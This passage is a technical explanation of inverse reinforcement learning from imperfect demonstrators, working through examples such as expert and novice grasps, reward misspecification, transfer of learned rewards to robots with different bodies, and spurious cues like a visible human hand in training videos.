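$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward available by taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ stands for the demonstrator's reliability. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones at any positive $\beta$.

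*Bayesian IRL* uses this formula to weigh candidate rewards. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains after the demonstrations.

*Maximum-entropy IRL* starts from the statistics of the demonstrations, such as how often the demonstrator visits each kind of state. Among all the distributions over runs that reproduce those statistics, it picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. In a version that Kim and colleagues use as a baseline, the demonstrator follows "soft" values:

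$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The action probabilities are again proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, but the soft value of a state rises with its number of good options. With $\beta = 1$, a state with ten options worth 1 each has a soft value of 3.30, while a state with a single option worth 3 has a soft value of 3. The modelled demonstrator is therefore more likely to go to the first state, although a perfect demonstrator would choose the second.

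Both methods infer how much the demonstrator values a behavior from how often the demonstrator does it. According to Kim and colleagues, maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give higher reward to states and actions that appear often in the demonstrations, whether or not they were good choices.

### Fifty experts and 150 novices

A case with one state and two options is enough to show the consequences. Suppose people are teaching a robot to pick up a pan, grasp A is better than grasp B, and every demonstrator makes 20 attempts. If $\Delta$ is the reward for A minus the reward for B, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of choosing A, and inverting the formula gives the inferred gap for an observed share $p$:

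$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Demonstrators | Attempts | Share choosing A | Inferred gap ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | 1,000 | 95% | ln(19) = 2.94 |
| 150 novices | 3,000 | 40% | −0.41 |
| All 200 together | 4,000 | 53.75% | 0.15 |

The experts' choices imply a large advantage for A. (A program that assumed the experts always chose optimally would infer no advantage, because they sometimes chose B, so both options would have to be optimal.) Adding the novices' choices cuts the inferred advantage by 95 per cent. With 225 novices, the advantage would be zero, and with more, the robot would learn to prefer B, the worse grasp.

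More recordings don't help if they come from the same sort of people. If novices choose A, the better grasp, in 40 per cent of 30 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.14 to 0.33, which still includes values that favour A. After 3,000 attempts with the same percentage, the interval runs from −0.48 to −0.33, so the program ranks the worse grasp higher with confidence.

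Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either, because the data determine only the product $\beta\Delta$. Doubling $\beta$ halves every gap in the table but doesn't change its sign. Under any positive $\beta$, a person who prefers A chooses it more than half the time.

Random noise, by contrast, shrinks the inferred gap without changing its sign. If the experts replaced half their choices with coin flips, they would choose A 72.5 per cent of the time, and the inferred gap would fall to 0.97. With coin flips for 90 per cent of their choices, they would still choose A 54.5 per cent of the time, for a gap of 0.18. More data of this kind would strengthen the evidence for the right answer. But 54.5 per cent is almost the same as the 53.75 per cent in the pooled data, so the overall share alone can't distinguish very noisy experts from a mixture of good experts and consistently mistaken novices.

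A reward gap that has the right sign but is too small can still lead to the wrong choice when the reward has to balance several things. Suppose grasp A also takes longer, which lowers its reward by 0.5 on the same scale. Grasp A is still clearly better overall if the gap is 2.94, but it is worse if the gap is 0.15.

If each recording is labeled with who made it, the program can estimate a separate reliability for each group. Kim and colleagues cite several methods of this type. In the example, the best fit with A preferred gives the experts a high $\beta$ and the novices a $\beta$ of zero, which removes the novices' influence. The best fit with B preferred treats the experts as random instead. With 50 experts and 150 novices, the first explanation fits much better, but with more than about 1,230 novices, the second fits better. Separate reliabilities make the inference much harder to overturn,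 but they still rely on the assumption that mistakes are random.

### How wrong the model of the demonstrator can be

A model is *misspecified* if it does not describe how the demonstrator behaves. Skalse and Abate (2022) give exact conditions for when a misspecified model still leads to a usable reward. They assume that the program has the demonstrator's exact policy in a finite environment, so the errors they describe would persist with unlimited data.

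The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, but the Boltzmann model is much more robust. If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, the reward inferred with the Boltzmann model has the right optimal policies if and only if the best action is also the most frequent one in every state. (If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent.) The experts in the example meet this condition, but the novices don't.

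This condition is weaker than near-optimality in one respect, because the demonstrator can be wrong most of the time. With five options, someone who chooses the best one 24 per cent of the time and each of the others 19 per cent of the time still reveals which is best. The condition is stricter in another respect, because it applies to every state separately. Someone who steers a heavy arm without allowing for its inertia may act correctly almost everywhere but rarely start braking on time, and the model will then infer that braking late has some value.

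A more demanding goal is to recover the correct ranking of all policies, so that the reward also distinguishes between failures. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model can still achieve this if its value of $\beta$ is wrong, but not if it is misspecified in any other way. The true $\beta$ must be the same in every state. A demonstrator who is steady in open space and shaky near the glass has no single $\beta$, so the inferred reward may still give the right optimal policy but the wrong relative severity of different failures.

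Those results classify a reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so they treat small and large errors alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can shift the inferred reward by almost the maximum distance.

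In the two-grasp example with $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator chooses A 50.025 per cent of the time if the reward gap is 0.001, and 49.975 per cent of the time if it is −0.001. The two policies are almost identical, but maximising the two rewards leads to opposite grasps. This instability arises when a demonstrator appears nearly indifferent, and unskilled demonstrators often appear that way even when the choice matters a lot. The preference inferred from the pooled data above would flip if the share choosing A fell by four percentage points.

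The discount factor $\gamma$ is another weak point. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a slightly wrong $\gamma$ would presumably lead to a similar ranking of policies. Their later paper shows that nothing guarantees it. Suppose the demonstrator's true discount factor is $\gamma_2$, the program assumes $\gamma_1$, and a reward $R$ explains the behaviour under $\gamma_1$. Then $R + \gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ explains it equally well. To an agent with discount factor $\gamma_2$, however, this second reward is equivalent to

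$$R + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

and since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, the extra term can swamp $R$ however close the two discount factors are. A similar result applies to small errors in the assumed dynamics.

These results all describe the worst case. A program biased toward small or simple rewards is unlikely to choose an enormous $\Phi$, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of allowed rewards can remove some of the counterexamples if the true reward stays in the set. The theorems show that a nearly correct model of the demonstrator doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they don't establish how often the error is large in practice.

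### Why behaviour cannot reveal the demonstrator's biases

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that correcting misspecification by learning the demonstrator's biases from the same recordings requires further assumptions. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*, so a demonstrator is a planner $p$ and a reward $R$, and the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

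Two opposite explanations fit the expert data, for example. The experts may prefer A by 2.94 and usually choose the option they like more ($\beta = 1$), or they may prefer B by 2.94 and usually choose the option they like less ($\beta = -1$). Either way, they would choose A on 95 per cent of attempts. More recordings cannot separate the two explanations, even in new environments, because experts with $\beta = -1$ would usually choose the option they like less there too.

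Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, though few people would take it seriously. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The simplest explanations tend to be degenerate. One is that the demonstrator wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Another is that the demonstrator wants to perform exactly the actions that $\pi$ contains, so every mistake was intentional. An explanation that separates a person's goals from realistic human biases takes longer to describe than either.

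Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could design a language that favours the right answer. But choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer. The paper concludes that IRL needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that nobody can infer from behaviour alone. Reddy and colleagues used one when they estimated the physics that Lunar Lander players had in mind, since they already knew that the players were trying to land between the flags. For a robot, a person's judgement that one run is better than another can also serve as a normative assumption.

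### When a known bias helps

If the program does know how a demonstrator goes wrong, the mistakes can help it infer how much better one choice is than another. When someone always picks grasp A over grasp B, the program can infer that A is better but not by how much. If they instead pick A 95 per cent of the time, following a Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$ of 1, it can infer a reward gap of 2.94. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved more generally that in some problems with one state and two actions, perfectly rational behaviour contains no information about which of many candidate rewards is correct, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely.

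Chan and colleagues also tested systematic biases by changing one part of a simulated person's planning at a time. Some simulated people were short-sighted, while others were too optimistic or overestimated their control over chance events. On 20 randomly generated problems with ten states each, they ran exact Bayesian inference over 64 candidate rewards, using the correct model of each person. Every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality.

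A driving simulation shows why inverse reinforcement learning relies on a near-optimal demonstrator. A car has to merge into traffic, and the simulated driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead using one of four reward functions.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of one method's inferred reward to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
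| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of $\ln 4 = 1.386$, so the program learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. That driver merged between the two other cars under all four rewards. The short-sighted drivers did the same when they cared little about speed, but they went off the road to overtake when they cared a lot, which revealed their preferences.

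The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength usually beat the Boltzmann assumption, and so did assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person.

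These experiments used only simulated people, each with a single known bias. Real operators have several biases at once, and the mixture varies from person to person. The experiments show how much a good model of human error would help, but not how to obtain one for someone teaching a robot to sweep.

### Bounding the errors instead of modelling them

Kim and colleagues' method requires someone to state an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by erring. This is cruder than a model of how the demonstrator errs. The program then keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits.

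To state this exactly, they describe each demonstrator by an *occupancy* $d$, which gives the discounted share of time spent on each combination of state and action. A policy's return under a reward $r$ is then the sum $r \cdot d$, and its shortfall is

$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} \; r \cdot d' - r \cdot d$$

where $d'$ ranges over every occupancy that some policy can produce. If demonstrator $k$ has occupancy $d_k$ and a declared limit $\epsilon_k$, the *feasible reward set* is

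$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{\, r : \text{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \,\}$$

with rewards scaled to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Setting every $\epsilon_k$ to zero brings back the original optimality condition.

In the two-grasp example, this scaling limits the gap $\Delta$ to between −1 and 1. Suppose the true reward is all on A, so that $\Delta = 1$. The experts then lose 0.05 by occasionally choosing B, and the novices lose 0.6. If those losses are the declared limits, the experts' data rule out every gap below −0.053, and the novices' data rule out nothing. A thousand more novices with the same limit would still rule out nothing, whereas in the Boltzmann calculation they would reverse the result. Adding a demonstrator leaves the other demonstrators' constraints in place, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same.

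But the limits have to be true. If someone said the novices lose at most 0.1, the program would discard every gap above 0.167, including the correct one.

Kim and colleagues proved two guarantees for the case in which no declared limit excludes a correct reward. Both concern the largest shortfall that an optimal demonstrator, with occupancy $d^*$, could have under any reward left in the set. One guarantee depends on closeness:

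$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} \text{SubOpt}(r, d^*) \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\}$$

The minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their limits. For the experts alone, it is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so one good demonstrator with a tight limit is enough to keep the bound small. Averaging several poor demonstrators doesn't keep it small, because the shortfall of their average is the average of their shortfalls, and the average of their limits, if correct, is at least that large.

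The other guarantee depends on coverage and doesn't require any demonstrator to be good. For every badly wrong reward, the data must include a demonstrator whose declared limit on how far they fall short of optimal rules that reward out. This happens when the limit nearly equals their shortfall under some correct reward and their shortfall would be larger under the wrong one. People who are each competent at a different part of a task can meet this condition together, but someone has to know almost exactly how much each of them loses on the other parts.

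Maximum-entropy IRL has no such guarantee, and the proof uses a more extreme version of the novices. One demonstrator chooses A almost every time, and several others always choose B. If all of them have $\beta = 1$, two who choose B are enough to make the fitted reward favour B by more than 0.5. If those who choose B have a lower fixed $\beta$, it takes more of them to reverse the preference, but it can still happen. The error stays large even though the nearly perfect demonstrator makes the closeness bound arbitrarily small.

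Kim and colleagues also constructed a case in which a reward fitted to rankings fails even though every ranking is correct and one demonstrator is optimal. The rankings compare good and mediocre demonstrators with a bad one but never with each other. The fitted reward assigns all the reward to the option that the mediocre demonstrators usually chose.

### What the feasible set leaves open

Even a correct feasible set contains many rewards. In the example, it includes a gap of zero and a slightly negative gap, both of which would be useless for training. The closeness guarantee doesn't exclude them because it measures how well the best behaviour would score under an inferred reward, not how well a robot trained on that reward would do the task. With a gap of −0.053, A scores only slightly below B, but a robot that maximises the reward will always choose B.

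In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise the common practice of picking an arbitrary reward from such a set and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards in the set. In the two-grasp example, that policy chooses A 95 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.05. It performs no better than the experts, but the novices' demonstrations can't make it worse. If the worst-case loss is too high for the purpose, they advise collecting more evidence.

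Kim and colleagues instead choose the single reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. With 50 experts and 150 novices, the average demonstrator chooses A slightly more than half the time, so this rule correctly selects a gap of 1. With more than 225 novices, the average demonstrator is worse than random, and the rule selects a gap of −0.053. Choosing a single reward this way therefore brings back some of the dependence on demonstrator quality that the feasible set had removed.

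They tested this rule on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one set of trials, each new demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew about a single, different portal. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal route under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
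|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most informative because every demonstrator there was poor. The feasible-set method combined what each of them knew, while maximum-entropy IRL learned little from 19 extra people. The comparison somewhat favors the feasible-set method, since the baseline used the same $\beta$ for every demonstrator instead of estimating who was more reliable. However, the feasible-set method also used one limit, 0.1, for everybody.

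In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators used one of five calculation tools correctly and made errors with the other four. With demonstrations from all five, the feasible-set version scored a perfect solution above a nearly perfect one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would get. It had learned to prefer common mistakes, as it does when a large majority of demonstrators are novices.

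Neither test involved a robot, and a robotics team would have trouble supplying the two things the method needs. One is recorded actions, which video lacks, and the other is a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance under a reward that nobody yet knows. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. The theory also assumes that all the demonstrators share the same actions and dynamics, because it measures each one's shortfall against the best that any policy could achieve in that one environment. Demonstrators with different bodies would each need a separate standard.

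## What a change of robot body does to a learned reward

A reward that perfectly explains one robot's behaviour can still lead to the wrong behaviour in a robot with a different body. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and several of them may lead to the same best behaviour with one body but very different behaviour with another.

### How a reward absorbs the demonstrator's dynamics

One source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which turns a reward $r$ into

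$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. Without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Noisy demonstrators don't resolve the ambiguity either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping shifts the soft value of every action in a state by the same amount, so a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model behaves identically under $r$ and $\hat{r}$.

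Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explained why this becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Many programs learn a reward $\hat{r}(s,a)$ for giving a command in a state, without looking at what happens next. If command $a$ always takes the old robot from $s$ to $T(s,a)$, the shaped reward is

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

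and the old robot's dynamics $T$ are now part of it. A new robot that gives the same command may end up somewhere else, but it still collects the reward for where the old robot would have gone.

Suppose a robot has to push a block into a zone. Each step with the block in the zone earns 1, every other step earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The old robot is weak, so a soft push doesn't move the block and a hard push puts it in the zone. The new robot is strong, so a soft push puts the block in the zone and a hard push sends it past the zone, where neither robot can retrieve it. For the old robot, having the block in the zone is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the starting position is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and a lost block is worth 0. Using these values as $\Phi$ gives the following rewards for the first push.

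| Push | Old robot's result | New robot's result | Learned reward for the command | Same shaping, using where the new robot's block goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Block stays put | Block in zone | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Hard | Block in zone | Block lost | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |

Once the block is in the zone or lost, every later step earns 0 after shaping. The learned reward favors a hard push for both robots. That is correct for the old robot, but the new robot loses the block. The last column shows that the same $\Phi$ would have done no harm if the program had computed it from the block's actual position instead of from the command.

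The numbers in the fourth column are the old robot's *advantages*, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. Fu and colleagues show that an unrestricted version of their method learns the soft form of these advantages, the one used in the maximum-entropy model, as its reward from an expert. This reward amounts to a record of what the expert would do, so it transfers about as badly as a copied policy.

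### Rewards that depend only on the state

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues propose making the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward $r(s)$ also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment equals the true reward plus a constant. The learned reward then leads to the right behaviour under any dynamics.

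The proof starts from the fact that two state-only rewards can explain the same soft-optimal behaviour only if, for some function $f$,

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

for every action. Nothing else in the equation depends on the action, so the average of $f(s')$ can't depend on it either. If the robot's possible moves connect the states well enough, $f$ has to be the same everywhere and contributes only a constant.

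"Well enough" has an exact meaning, which Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state, and chains of links must join every pair of states. This condition fails for a robot that must move one tile at every step on a chequered floor. From a white tile it can reach only black ones, and from a black tile only white ones, so no white tile is linked to a black one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, let $f$ be 0 on white tiles and 10 on black tiles. This adds 9 to the reward of every white tile and −10 to that of every black one. On any walk from a white tile the additions cancel in pairs, since $9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 0$, so they cannot be inferred from the robot's behaviour. But a second robot that can stand still would collect an extra 9 per step by staying on a white tile, wherever the goal is. The problem would disappear if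 the first robot could also stand still.

The theorem has further conditions that matter for mixed-quality data. The true reward must not depend on actions, which rules out tasks where effort or energy counts. The expert must also be soft-optimal for the true reward, and the program must recover the expert's policy exactly. Removing actions from the reward does not correct a poor demonstrator's mistakes. If the expert drops the pens beside the glass, the program can learn a reward for pens on the table, and that mistaken reward will transfer to a new robot.

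Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only. This is too strong, because Ng and colleagues' result allows shaping that depends on the state the robot actually reaches, as in the last column of the table. When the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward must not depend on the command.

### Testing the idea on a damaged robot

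In *adversarial IRL*, the method that Fu and colleagues built on this argument, a policy practises while a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $f$ is a learned score, unrelated to the function in the proof. The network $g$ is the reward, and $h$ is included to capture shaping that could otherwise end up in $g$. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, perfect training makes $g$ equal the true reward and $h$ equal the optimal value function, each up to a constant. Engineers then discard $h$ and train the new robot on $g$.

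In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues replaced the dynamics with new random ones, a policy trained on this reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that also depended on actions was only slightly better than random.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The program learned a reward from an intact ant running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy.

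| What the damaged ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. But it scored only 41 per cent as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The earlier method failed even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't sufficient if the rest of the method can't learn the task.

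The restriction can also lower performance when the body doesn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. One possible reason is that the true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for effort. All these experiments used demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward, so they tested a change of body only with good demonstrators.

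Rewards learned from video don't depend on commands, because the recordings contain none. But video frames show the robot as well as the task, so these rewards can depend on the shape of the arm or the presence of a hand, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### Choosing which bodies demonstrate

Demonstrations under several sets of dynamics can remove ambiguity that would remain after any number of demonstrations under one set. In the block example, an expert with the strong robot would push softly. A reward that depends only on the command can't favour both the hard push and the soft one, but a reward for having the block in the zone explains both experts' choices.

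In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which dynamics to collect demonstrations under when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Each round, their program picks an environment from a fixed list, and the expert demonstrates there. The environments share a reward but differ in dynamics. A robotics lab could do something similar by changing the mass or friction of objects between rounds.

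They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, so that learning the reward means learning the weights $\theta$. If $V_P^*(\theta)$ is the best achievable value under dynamics $P$, with a bonus for randomness as in the maximum-entropy model, then the information that $P$ provides about the weights is the curvature

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P^*(\theta)$$

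The curvature is large in directions where a small change to the weights would visibly change the expert's behaviour. It is zero for changes that amount to potential shaping, and for changes to the reward of states the expert can't reach. The program first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then keeps choosing the environment that offers the most information relative to what it has already collected.

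After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the value that a robot with dynamics $P$ loses by training on the learned reward is, under some conditions on $n$ and $m$,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\theta_n, P) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right)$$

The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In that term, $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that accounts for noise. The second term, which doesn't shrink, depends on $g_\perp(P)$ and on $B_\theta$, a limit on the size of the weights. Here $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much good behaviour under $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. More recordings of the same bodies therefore can't help with aspects of the reward that matter only for a new body.

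Villin and colleagues tested the rewards on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. There were two sets of training environments, one in which all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree and one that included some near-duplicates and some unusual environments.

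| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The last two rows show that a learned reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the inferred reward led to a larger worst-case shortfall than a policy copied directly. These rewards could depend on actions, so they were susceptible to the entanglement described above. Variety among the training environments made far more difference than the rule for choosing them, at least when the variety was even.

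Active choice helped most in a set of 100 small mazes, where 20 demonstrations chosen from the start by the active rule did as well as 100 collected by cycling. The program often chose mazes with no route to any goal. These are useful because an expert's random wandering in them shows that no reachable tile is better than another.

Villin and colleagues then considered demonstrators who don't match the program's assumptions. If a demonstrator is noisier or steadier than assumed, the inferred reward changes only in scale, as in the two-grasp example, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

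A demonstrator who is mistaken about the task does more lasting damage, because the guarantee then contains an extra term equal to the demonstrator's largest shortfall in any of the listed environments. In the paper's words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias," so the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs.

This analysis covers only modest errors and assumes that one slightly wrong reward explains the expert's behavior under all the listed dynamics. Data from several bodies may well violate that assumption. For example, if a person is steady with a familiar gripper and shaky with a new one, their demonstrations would scale the reward by a different factor on each body, and no single constant would correct both. The theory also requires a finite environment and the same states and actions for every body, so it would not apply if one gripper had an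 extra command.

### A slow body or a poor demonstrator?

A reward learned from data pooled across robot bodies can give good demonstrations low scores because the body is slow. In Zakka and colleagues' data, a good run by the short stick takes about 82 steps, which is more than one standard deviation slower than the long stick's average of 48. A reward that penalised slowness would therefore score the short stick's best runs as poor. It would also rate a clumsy 80-step run by the long stick above a typical run by the gripper.

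One way to avoid this is to hide the length of the videos. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on 21 types of robot and reduces every clip to eight frames during training, so that the model can't use length as a stand-in for quality. This keeps the model from penalizing a robot for having a slow body, but it also makes it harder to notice a demonstrator who was needlessly slow.

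Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration separately for *feasibility* and *optimality*. They give the example of three cars driving around an obstacle to the same goal. The first can turn freely, the second can only make right-angle turns, and the third can't turn at all. The first car's best route is the fastest, but neither of the other cars can follow it.

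To score feasibility, they let the new robot move at random in a simulator and train a network to predict which command leads from one state to the next. They then use this network to make the robot follow the demonstration from the same starting point. If $F$ is the average distance between the demonstrated path and the path the robot manages, the score is

$$w_f = 1 - \frac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

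limited to the range from 0 to 1. The thresholds $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ allow for errors that build up even when the robot could follow the path. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, later derived a feasibility score by training a policy on a separate decision problem designed for the purpose.

The optimality score adjusts a demonstration's total reward for its starting position, since a run that begins next to the goal earns more without being better. Cao and Sadigh therefore need each demonstration's total reward, but not the reward function itself. Someone trying to learn a reward from video usually has neither. Their feasibility score is also designed for imitation, where a path that the robot can't follow is of little use. For reward learning, a video of such a path may still be useful, because its last frame shows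 what the finished task looks like.

### When a visible hand predicts success

The body can mislead a reward model even when every label is correct. Suppose a team collects 100 successful videos of a task, mostly showing people, and 100 failed ones, mostly showing robots that were still learning.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand visible | 90 | 10 |
| Robot only | 10 | 90 |

The rule "a video shows a success if a human hand is visible" classifies 180 of the 200 videos correctly, or 90 per cent, without using any information about the task. A model that relied on it would give every human video a 90 per cent chance of success and every robot video a 10 per cent chance. It would therefore score the ten robot successes low and the ten human failures high.

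The real trouble starts when a robot practises with this reward. No hand ever appears, so success and failure earn the same low score and the robot has nothing to learn from. Testing the model on more videos from the same collection wouldn't expose the fault, because the rule would again be right about 90 per cent of the time. Testing it on robot videos alone would, provided someone checked the successes separately. (Overall accuracy on the robot videos is also 90 per cent, since nearly all of them are failures.)

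A model could do better than 90 per cent by looking at the objects, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. A hand is large and visible in nearly every frame, while the difference between success and failure may be a pen a few centimetres from a glass. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) found that discriminators used as rewards exploit irrelevant features that distinguish expert recordings from the robot's, which lowers performance. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) traces one form of the problem to the common practice of pooling expert demonstrations from several sources.

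There is similar evidence from policies trained on large robot datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They measure such accidental links by normalised mutual information,

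$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where $u$ is a relevant factor, $v$ an irrelevant one, $I$ the information they share and $H$ the entropy of each. The result is 0 for unrelated factors and 1 if each determines the other. For success and the visible hand in the table above, it is 0.53.

Collecting more videos in the same proportions would leave that figure unchanged. Adding 80 robot successes would help but wouldn't be enough, because people would still succeed in 90 per cent of their videos and robots in only 50 per cent. The link disappears only if both groups have the same success rate, for example after adding 80 human failures as well. If new recordings are too expensive, the team could give each human success and each robot failure one-ninth the weight of any other video. This would reduce statistical precision, since the 200 weighted videos would carry about as much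 information as 72 equally weighted ones.

Real datasets share some of this structure. The human videos in *Robometer*'s training set come from sources such as recordings of people in kitchens, while many of its failures come from robot policies and from datasets made for detecting robot failures. The training set also contains many successful robot demonstrations, which should weaken the link between robot bodies and failure.

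### When the controls hold a capable person back

Sometimes the demonstrator knows what to do but has poor controls. A person steering a robot arm with a simple joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all of them at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, ask how a robot can learn from such demonstrations and then outperform them. Formally, the demonstrator in state $s$ can use only a subset $\mathcal{A}^e(s)$ of the robot's actions $\mathcal{A}$.

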